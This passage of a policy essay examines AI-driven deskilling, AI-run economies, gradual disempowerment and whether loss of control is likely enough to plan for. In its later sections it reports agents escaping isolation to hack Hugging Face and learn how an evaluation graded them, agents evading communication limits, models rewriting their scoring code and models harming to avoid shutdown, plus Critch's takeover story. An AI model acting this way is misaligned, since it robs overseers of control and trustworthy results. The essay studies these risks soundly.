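Researchers have run more randomised trials on learning, and these show that AI can leave people worse at a task once it is gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved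 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone, and skipped nearly twice as many.

That gap was probably too large, because the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have left more of them in the AI group. A second trial used a separate test to exclude people, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI also did worse once it was removed. The sessions lasted only about 10 to 15 minutes, and in the fraction trials at least, pay did not depend on correct answers. Some participants may therefore have lost interest when the help disappeared.

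The results also varied with how people used the assistant. In the second trial, participants who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

Studies of other skills have had mixed results. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later unaided test and saved no significant time, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment with 211 people in which Contractor and Reyes found that AI raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain lasted at least a week. It was concentrated among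 people who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the AI.

AI tutors have produced some of the better results. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which an AI tutor outperformed an active-learning class. The tool's design seems to matter. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 harmed high school students' later work without it, while a version that guided them towards the answer did less harm.

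*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a much longer and more worrying study, in which Strömberg and colleagues (2026) used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between users and non-users may explain part of the result. Still, a school that looked only at homework would have thought its students were improving. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles, which people solved better with AI than they later did without it.

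### From individuals to whole societies

Most of the learning experiments measure whether people acquire a skill, not whether they lose one they already have, so they are more relevant to the next generation of workers than to the current one. They also test whether someone can do a task alone, which is a somewhat different skill from noticing that an AI system has done it badly. And because they rarely retrain anyone afterwards, they provide little evidence about whether people could rebuild a lost ability in time.

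Adding up individual test scores also cannot show whether a society is enfeebled. A country could manage well if most accountants forgot how to audit by hand, as long as a few hundred kept the skill and other institutions could call on them. It could also eventually lose the skill, even if every working accountant still had it, if firms stopped training new ones. An experiment that lasts 15 minutes, or even three months, cannot detect either change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many individual losses could add up to wider social harm, but calls this possibility "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack methods to measure it.

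### Autonomy and the exchange of skills

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that deskilling threatens human autonomy even if AI always acts in people's best interests. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- People have autonomy, and nothing can adequately compensate them for losing it.
- AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
- People will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for themselves only brings worse results.
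- Institutions will come to favour AI's decisions and resist human ones.

Skills fade when people stop using them, and those who want to take charge of their lives again may need a long time to relearn how.

People would need the ability to correct AI even if it never made a mistake, because people who cannot judge an AI system's decisions cannot tell whether it is still acting in their interests. Krook's future would therefore still count as enfeeblement under the three tests.

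Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers unable to manage them. Krook's example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father had such control for 13 years. Her case illustrates lost power better than lost skill because, as Krook notes, she went on touring and performing complicated routines throughout. Krook also uses the 13 years to suggest that relearning lost skills could be slow, but Spears spent that time waiting to regain her legal rights, not relearning how to use them.

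Krook accepts that handing decisions to machines can bring large benefits. In one comparison of insurance claims, Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. But Krook argues that a car built to prevent all harm might refuse to take someone to a friend's birthday party on a wet night. Someone who thinks fewer injuries can make up for such a restriction will reject the first assumption, and much of the argument depends on it.

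The other main reply is that societies have always exchanged old skills for new ones. Most people in rich countries cannot grow their own food or make their own clothes, but they are not helpless, because other people can. Research on earlier technologies gives this view some support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts early findings of harm from generative AI with large reviews of calculators and of technology use in later life, which point the other way. It calls the idea that generative AI may be different "an argued hypothesis, not a finding".

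There are reasons to take that hypothesis seriously. Someone using a calculator still has to decide which sum to do and whether the answer is plausible, but a modern AI system can do both. When people stopped making their own clothes, other people still had the skill, but a skill handed to AI may end up with nobody. *Brainrot* (2026) adds that AI can interfere with learning new skills as well as keeping old ones, which would make it harder to replace old skills with new ones, though part of its evidence is Shen and Tamkin's study of only 52 developers.

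A more radical version of the reply is that some human checks are not worth keeping. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that where AI was better than people at a task, the two together did worse than AI alone. Most of those experiments used older systems, but Goh and colleagues (2024) found something similar with GPT-4, which scored 92% by itself on a test of diagnostic reasoning, while doctors using it scored 76%. If results like these hold in practice, patients might be better off if doctors could not overrule the AI.

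These results are averages, however, and a health service also has to worry about an error that a widely used system repeats in every hospital. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London raised this concern in comments for the Science Media Centre. To catch such an error, some doctors would still need to be able to diagnose patients without the AI, and to do so often enough to notice when its answers were wrong, though not every doctor would need to match it on a typical case.

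## What an AI-run economy would be

A country could keep enough doctors, engineers and officials who can work without AI to avoid enfeeblement, and still have an economy that rarely needs them. How close it is to that point depends on three shares:

- the share of work that AI systems do, including physical work by machines they control
- the share of economic decisions that AI systems make, such as whom to hire, what to charge and where to invest
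- the share of transactions in which AI systems act for both the buyer and the seller

In an AI-run economy, all three shares are above half, and production could continue with little human labour or judgement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised.

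AI's shares of work, decisions and transactions are all hard to measure. If competition makes AI labour cheap, the price of AI's work understates how much it does. Valuing the same work at what people would have charged overstates it, because nobody would have bought so much at that price. Decisions are even harder to measure, because a manager who approves two hundred AI-drafted orders an hour formally makes every decision but probably changes very few. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone, so many decisions may not clearly belong to either. Transactions are better measured by value than by number, because trading programs can make a huge number of stock trades while people still run the shops.

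### Unemployment, ownership and central planning

Unemployment figures could mislead about whether an economy is AI-run. In an ordinary deep recession, unemployment is high and factories stand idle, but the people who still have jobs do most of the work that remains. An AI-run economy could have low unemployment, for example if most people worked in hotels and theatres while AI systems produced nearly everything else. Wage figures could mislead too. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy in which total pay can shrink because fewer jobs need a person, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

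Concentrated ownership is a different problem from an AI-run economy because it concerns who receives the profits, not who makes the decisions. One family could own every firm in a country and still depend on millions of employees, who could strike. AI systems could also run an economy in which every citizen held an equal stake. The two problems may well arrive together, but sharing out the profits would not put people back in charge of the decisions.

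An AI-run economy would not need a central plan. It could consist of millions of competing AI agents, with no central office through which a government could change the economy's course. Under central planning by computer, by contrast, a ministry's system might set every factory's output while people did the work. AI would then make a large share of the decisions but do little of the work, and AI systems would trade little with each other because the plan would replace the market.

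### Why firms and governments serve people

Gradual disempowerment means that human influence over the economy, culture and the state shrinks step by step as AI replaces human participation, without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons institutions serve people. First, people steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, institutions depend on people. The researchers think this dependence matters more, although it is easy to overlook because no society has been without it.

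People can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas are paid to supply it, and because the buyers earn money from useful work of their own. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms therefore need people both as workers and as customers.

Competition could push firms to replace workers with AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages and payroll taxes also apply only to people, not to AI systems. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision might be too slow to survive. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would give firms more reason to automate.

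The need for customers may not restrain firms from automating, though it looks like a stronger protection because workers who lose their pay also stop buying. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows why. In its basic model, demand for an industry's products falls as the average level of automation rises. If the industry has ten equal firms, one that automates keeps all of its savings on wages but bears only about a tenth of the resulting lost sales, so all ten may automate further than is good for them as a group. Kulveit and colleagues add that other AI-run businesses could become the main customers, for example by buying ever more computing equipment.

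Governments need people to pay taxes, provide security and administer the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order to shoot. If AI systems generated most of the tax revenue, watched the streets and applied the law, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens and have less to fear from protests.

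The nearest real examples are rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers spend heavily on their citizens but allow them little say. They are better evidence that people can be comfortable and still lack power. Norway is evidence that oil income doesn't automatically take power from citizens, because it was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that stopped needing them.

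### How losses in one area spread to others

Culture has depended on people because, until now, ideas have spread only through human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear along with their communities. AI systems can now write stories, hold conversations and pass ideas to one another, which weakens this limit on destructive ideologies.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small. The case shows that AI systems can easily reproduce such a pattern, but people did much of the spreading, so it doesn't show a culture that can continue without them.

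Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state tries to repair a failing economy, or voters try to repair a failing state, they often move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can then afford to live, but they depend on the government for their livelihood, and it depends less on them. If the government also restricts AI-generated propaganda, it gains power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct control of the government would limit that power, but would also make it easier for anyone who could manipulate public opinion to sway policy. AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying against all of these measures.

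An AI-run economy could disempower people in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though total output is rising.

An AI-run economy would not always lead to loss of control or enfeeblement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence does not necessarily produce disempowerment. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that definition, a country that let AI systems run its factories but could still change their goals by an ordinary vote would not be permanently disempowered.

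### The production web and agent economies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined how such an economy might form in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, and managers soon let it run their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

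At first people benefit from cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the companies are well defended and supply too many basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies eventually exhaust resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

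Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate and keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition drives it. He compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one member wanders off. Correcting a single company or AI system would therefore achieve little.

The story is more convincing about how companies might stop needing people than about how people die. Farmland and water would run short over years, and everyone would see it happening. In the version with automated banks, Critch answers that governments could by then shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who rely on them. This assumes that every major government had let things go that far. Critch argues that they might, because countries with loose rules would attract the companies and boom, and stricter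 countries would then relax their rules or lose importance.

Trade between AI systems is also becoming a practical design problem. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user wants more. If such deals became common, AI's share of transactions would rise sharply, but people would still choose to take the holiday and might still clean the rooms.

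Tomašev and colleagues classify economies of AI agents by whether they were designed or emerged by accident, and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They expect that, by default, such an economy will emerge by accident and be closely connected to the human one. The danger is a faster version of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. They also cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals, so people with weaker assistants could lose a little in every transaction.

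Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for AI agents, which could stop a crash from spreading. In Critch's story, a separate currency prevents regulators from seeing what the companies are doing. The two currencies differ in who designs them and who can inspect them. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest human oversight wherever agents' money is exchanged for ordinary money, but that would reveal little about companies that seldom needed to exchange it.

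### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how an economy could grow while depending less on human work. Suppose that

output = K^0.3 × (L + A)^0.7

where K is capital such as land, buildings and ordinary machines, L is human labour and A is AI labour. K stays fixed, and there are always 100 units of human labour. AI labour rises from 0 to 900 units, each as productive as a unit of human labour. In a competitive market, every unit of labour earns what one more unit would add to output. The government taxes income from human work at 30% and all other income at 15%. The table sets output at 100 before AI arrives.

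| | No AI labour | 900 units of AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 501 |
| Income from human work | 70 | 35 |
| Income from AI labour | 0 | 316 |
| Income from other capital | 30 | 150 |
| Tax from human work | 21 | 10.5 |
| Tax from all other income | 4.5 | 69.9 |
| Human work's share of income | 70% | 7% |
| Human work's share of tax revenue | 82% | 13% |

Output rises about fivefold because total labour rises tenfold and 10^0.7 is about 5. Wages halve because each worker now shares the same land, buildings and machines with nine units of AI labour.

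The government's total revenue more than triples, from 25.5 to 80.4. It could replace all the lost wages, at a cost of 35, and still have more to spend than before. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether it would choose to, because people's work now provides about an eighth of its income. The shift does not depend on other income being taxed at a lower rate. If all income were taxed at the same rate, human work's share of revenue would fall from 70% to 7%.

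AI does 90% of the labour in this example, but the calculation doesn't cover decisions or transactions, so people could still be running every firm.

### Testing the assumptions

The fall in wages depends on K staying fixed, which is unlikely when output and the return on capital have both risen fivefold. If K also grew tenfold, output would rise tenfold and wages would return to their original level. But human work would still earn 7% of all income and provide 13% of tax revenue, because K does not affect those shares in this formula. The argument about governments therefore holds even if wages do not fall.

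In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. Their model ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, and assumes that machines take over steadily harder ones. Under their assumptions, wages are lowest if capital stays fixed and highest if it adjusts instantly. The worked example holds capital fixed, so it shows the pessimistic end of the range.

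Their simulations show how much depends on whether any tasks remain for people:

- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise with it indefinitely.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated, while growth eventually reaches 18% a year.
- If a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks for people, wages collapse but begin to recover after about nine years, once enough new capital exists.

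These scenarios illustrate how a model behaves, and nobody knows which pattern real tasks follow. The results also worsen when some resource is permanently scarce. When Korinek and Suh assumed that minerals or other fixed resources receive a tenth of all income, wages in the gradual scenario peaked after about ten years and then declined.

The example also assumes that AI and human labour are interchangeable. Edhan and Hellman find that more AI labour reduces workers' total income if it can easily replace people, but increases it if the two work better together. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) go further, arguing that a falling labour share usually raises wages. They estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all 12 industrialised countries they studied, and that its decline accounted for 16% of real wage growth in the United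 States between 1954 and 2019. Their finding is a good reason not to treat every fall in labour's share as bad for workers. It is much less informative about a fall to 7%, because in their model wages decline once the share drops below that wage-maximising level.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. Nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same job, so wages stop rising with output and labour's share of GDP approaches zero. Even so, Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up an AI-free zone, produce as they did before and earn their old wages.

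The proof works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. In the worked example, the AI-free zone would also need land and machines, for which AI-run businesses would pay five times as much as before. Restrepo acknowledges this exception, but notes that the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise. In the example, that total rises from 100 to 185. Someone with a job and a typical share of the country's property is better off, even without owning any AI, while someone with only a job loses half their income.

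Restrepo's end point may also be distant. He cites an estimate that the world's computers can perform 10^21 operations a second, and estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. On those figures, the world's computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The comparison is crude, because a computer may need far less computing power than a brain for a particular job.

Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" for the point at which an AI-run economy can pay for its own expansion. From then on, the savings of those who own capital and AI labour can finance further automation without any savings from workers. Before that point, automation that cuts wages too quickly can reduce the savings that fund it. A highly automated economy might therefore still depend on people's savings after it no longer needed most of them to work.

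### People as owners, voters and workers

One objection is that people would still own the AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies that AI systems run and people own. It argues that the returns from automation will have to go somewhere, and that a human owner has no reason to let an AI system spend the company's assets on the system's own aims. Owners can stop such spending if they notice it. But shareholders who could not follow the company's decisions, or who had lost the skill of judging them, might collect dividends for years without controlling the company.

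Kulveit and colleagues mention an argument by Millidge that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology advances rapidly. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is only a partial guide to an AI-run economy, because the aristocrats lost power to other people and many of them stayed rich.

People would also keep their votes, and governments listen to voters they do not profit from. Pensioners in many democracies pay little tax on work but have a great deal of political influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain what the laws meant. A government could also weaken the vote itself at less risk if strikes could not stop production and it did not need soldiers' cooperation to enforce its orders.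 Pensioners have never had to defend their votes under those conditions. The objection that people would keep their votes is strongest early on, while they still have other leverage to protect elections.

Demand for human services could last much longer. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which a society may reserve for people even when machines could do them. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. But when they simulated a government that slowed automation to maximise wage growth, the country eventually gave up almost all the output it could have had. A country competing with others might find that hard to sustain.

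Restrepo thinks hospitality, live performance and similar work may stay human because growth does not depend on it and using computers for it would be expensive. He is less sure that people would insist on a human when the stakes are high, and asks whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it. Either way, pay for such work has a ceiling in his model, so the work could provide jobs but would not stop labour's share of income from shrinking.

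Public services could slow the decline in labour's share of the economy. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) shows that this share rises when spending shifts towards public services, because they use more labour than private firms do. A country might employ many more teachers and carers as factory jobs disappeared. The government would need these workers to deliver its services, but it would pay them from taxes on AI, so their jobs would last only as long as it chose to fund them. Judges and police officers would be a more effective check on the government than teachers and carers, since they could refuse to carry out unlawful orders.

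Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the idea that society would drift towards disempowerment without fighting back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the protests, political movements and personal resistance that new technologies have often provoked. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds, and the expectation of powerful AI could alone cause upheaval before it arrives.

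This is a fair criticism of the smooth decline they describe, though they do consider resistance. They argue that resistance may fail because companies, governments and individuals each gain from using more AI, and because AI could make it harder for people to organise. Neither side offers evidence on how strong resistance would be. Timing would matter a lot, because a general strike can halt an economy in which people do most of the work but would barely affect one in which they do a tenth of it.

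## Are these outcomes likely and grave enough to plan for?

People may go on doing most of the world's work for centuries, and engineers may always be able to switch their AI systems off. The case for preparing anyway rests on five premises:

1. Loss of control, enfeeblement or an AI-run economy could occur within a planning horizon.
2. These outcomes would be grave and hard to reverse.
3. Preparation takes too long to await clear proof.
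4. Useful measures are affordable now.
5. Governments can take them without doing greater harm.

The argument needs all five premises, because a danger can be real and still not be worth preparing for if every remedy is ruinous. Premises 1 and 2 concern the danger. The other three concern the response, and a later section examines them.

Premise 1 is only that the outcomes could occur, so governments must still judge how small a chance is worth planning for. The Thames Barrier gives a rough guide. It guards against a storm tide with a one in a thousand chance of occurring each year, or about 2.5% over 25 years. Governments therefore don't need to think loss of control is likely before they plan for it, though they do need more than a coherent story. Twenty-five years is a reasonable horizon for AI because it is long enough to train a new generation of engineers and covers many of the dates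 that forecasters give.

### How soon AI could be capable enough

Bengio and colleagues describe four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it slows, AI systems become useful assistants. If it continues, they can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. The OECD considers all four plausible, but a stall at the 2025 level is already hard to reconcile with the past year's jump in Remote Labor Index scores.

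The three outcomes require different levels of AI. Enfeeblement could happen even if progress slowed, because the tool that may have weakened the Polish doctors' skills only looked for growths in the bowel. A system that could resist attempts to stop it would probably require progress to continue or accelerate. An AI-run economy would also require capable robots, and even in the accelerating scenario AI still largely trails people at physical tasks in 2030.

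Expert timelines mostly forecast AI's capabilities, not loss of control. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, both just inside a 25-year horizon. This is a demanding milestone because it covers every such occupation, and AI could take over most accounting or programming long before then. The dates would be later if they accounted for the chance that AI reaches the milestone after 2100 or never.

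In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data, and it thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company's rate of improvement on tasks with clear goals, and outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

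The estimate matters because AI that speeds up its own development could make the long timelines obsolete. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI experts gave this a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters gave it 8%, or 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This threefold speed-up is not directly comparable with METR's doubling, which starts from a later period when progress was already faster.

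There is also evidence that AI research will be harder to automate than METR's figure suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading agents produced. If progress depends mainly on choosing good questions, doing well-specified tasks twice as fast would shorten the wait for more capable AI by much less than half.

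### A powder keg without a spark

Stix and colleagues argue that society will very probably face loss of control at some point, although they don't estimate when or how likely it is. They expect AI systems to become more capable, and companies and governments to gain more from connecting those systems to sensitive infrastructure and letting them act there. As those gains grow, they expect restrictions that seemed prudent at first to be seen as giving up too much. They argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain for itself, everything it needs to cause loss of control except a trigger.

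The trigger is a malfunction, which could be misalignment or an ordinary fault. Users found one such fault in early language models, which answered a question about a rare string of letters by explaining the word "distribute". Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never develop a fault. Stix and colleagues conclude that a vulnerable society can only try to keep disaster "suspended" through testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do. It would have to repeat this work whenever a system gained new abilities or was put to a new use.

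Premise 1 requires more than the conclusion that a disaster would come eventually. A 1% yearly chance of a disastrous malfunction adds up to about 22% over 25 years, but a 0.01% yearly chance adds up to only 0.25%. The total could stay small forever if engineers learned from each fault. For example, a yearly chance that starts at 1% and halves every year never adds up to more than 2%. Commercial aviation became safer by learning from crashes, but the rest of the world survived those crashes and might not survive a disastrous AI malfunction.

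Much also depends on how society would become vulnerable, since once it is, a trigger is enough by definition. Stix and colleagues describe two routes. People may give a system too much access, perhaps because they misjudge it, or a system may get around the limits they set. The incidents of 2026 are small examples of both. Anthropic left an internet connection open by mistake. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, add that other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. These incidents make unplanned access more plausible, but they are much weaker evidence that a utility would give an AI system control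 of a power grid with no way to take it back.

### What the experiments support

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the October 2026 review mentioned earlier, is a useful check on such arguments because it evaluates the quality of the experiments. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured the right property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

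| Property | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Acting autonomously | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing a wrong goal learned in training | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in how success is scored | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible |
| Deceiving people strategically | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative: two studies conflict |
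| Understanding its own situation | Weakly implausible |

These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean improbable. For example, one study trained models on tasks that were progressively easier to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that scored them, which they had not been trained to do. They did this in under 1% of trials, but further training failed to eliminate it. Another study put 16 models in a fictional crisis where they could preserve their goals only by doing harm. Models did harm to avoid shutdown, but because the scenario left them no other option, they may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive.

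The ratings also depend on how strict the scoring is. Most of the properties fall to "speculative" under stricter scoring. More generous scoring raises autonomy and strategic deception to "highly plausible" and changes the direction of the evidence on situational awareness. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet their main ratings put no property above "weakly plausible". They also cite a warning by Summerfield and colleagues (2025) that researchers may be reading human-like strategy into AI behaviour, as some did with apes in the language studies of the 1970s.

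This weakens the case for premise 1, but the review covers only models available up to mid-2025. Its most negative finding, on situational awareness, is outdated, since models now often recognise tests. Researchers are also finding advanced models harder to monitor.

Poor situational awareness is not necessarily reassuring either, since Anthropic's models attacked real companies partly because they misread where they were.

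The reviewers considered only AI systems that seek power. They left out unpredictable systems with no such aim and people who gradually hand over control, so their ratings don't apply to the simple malfunctions Apollo describes or to enfeeblement. Experiments can't easily settle the question either. A fully realistic test of whether a model can escape and copy itself would risk letting it do so, and the reviewers think strong evidence on the most dangerous properties may be impossible to obtain responsibly. They recommend sustained investment in better testing, without diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence.

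### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case against expecting any of these outcomes soon. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that new AI methods affect society only after someone has turned them into products, organisations have adopted the products, and people have changed how they work. Each stage limits how quickly this can happen, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. They expect people to stay in charge, with more and more of their work consisting of controlling AI. They also consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea.

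Adoption so far partly supports them. According to Bengio and colleagues, medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often takes another three to five years to reach widespread use. But coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years of release, and general-purpose AI has spread through the United States faster than the internet did.

Slow adoption is a stronger argument against an AI-run economy than against the other two outcomes, because such an economy cannot exist until AI has spread through farming, construction and transport. It does little to rule out loss of control. The models that attacked outside systems in 2026 were still being tested, so the attacks did not depend on any industry adopting them. Slow adoption could also make enfeeblement harder to notice, because no single step would look alarming.

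Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their view. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while institutions change slowly. METR's estimate is relevant to Narayanan's exception because a doubled pace at one company is an early sign of what might lead to a discontinuity, though it is not one itself.

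Their disagreement with premise 1 is also smaller than it looks, because the essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities for the others. A median forecast is of limited use to emergency planners, who also have to prepare for rarer, more severe events, such as the storm surges the Thames Barrier was built to stop.

Officials mostly take a position between alarm and dismissal. The House of Lords Library quotes the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". McCallum of MI5 said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but called it reckless to ignore the potential for harm. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that before the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, American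 policymakers could see many of the forces at work but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. They want leaders to be ready to adapt their plans, whether or not those leaders expect much from AI.

Premise 1 is therefore easiest to defend for enfeeblement in particular institutions, which needs no great advance in AI, and for a loss of control that does serious but limited damage. It is harder to defend for a fully AI-run economy within 25 years. The evidence is weakest for an AI system that takes control of the world and keeps it, the outcome that dominates public debate.

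### Whether AI could kill everyone

Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch them in time. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon (2025) of RAND examined how an AI system could physically kill everyone using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate, rather than what it might want. They could not describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but they could not rule one out.

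Humans would be hard to wipe out because they are numerous, adaptable and spread across almost every kind of land. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. The researchers concluded that an AI system would need all four of the following to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. An AI system that depended on human-run power stations, for instance, would shut down after killing the people who ran them. Governments can watch for each of these four conditions or try to prevent it.

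The study cannot rule out a method that nobody has thought of, which is what people who worry about superintelligence fear most. But it does mean that anyone who wants a government to plan specifically for extinction now has to explain how it would happen, or why the lack of an explanation should not matter.

Premise 2, though, requires much less than extinction. A pandemic that killed one person in a thousand would kill eight million people. Most of the scenarios whose costs Stix and colleagues estimated also fall short of extinction, and their claim that loss of control is hard to avoid includes these limited disasters.

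### Decisive and accumulative risk

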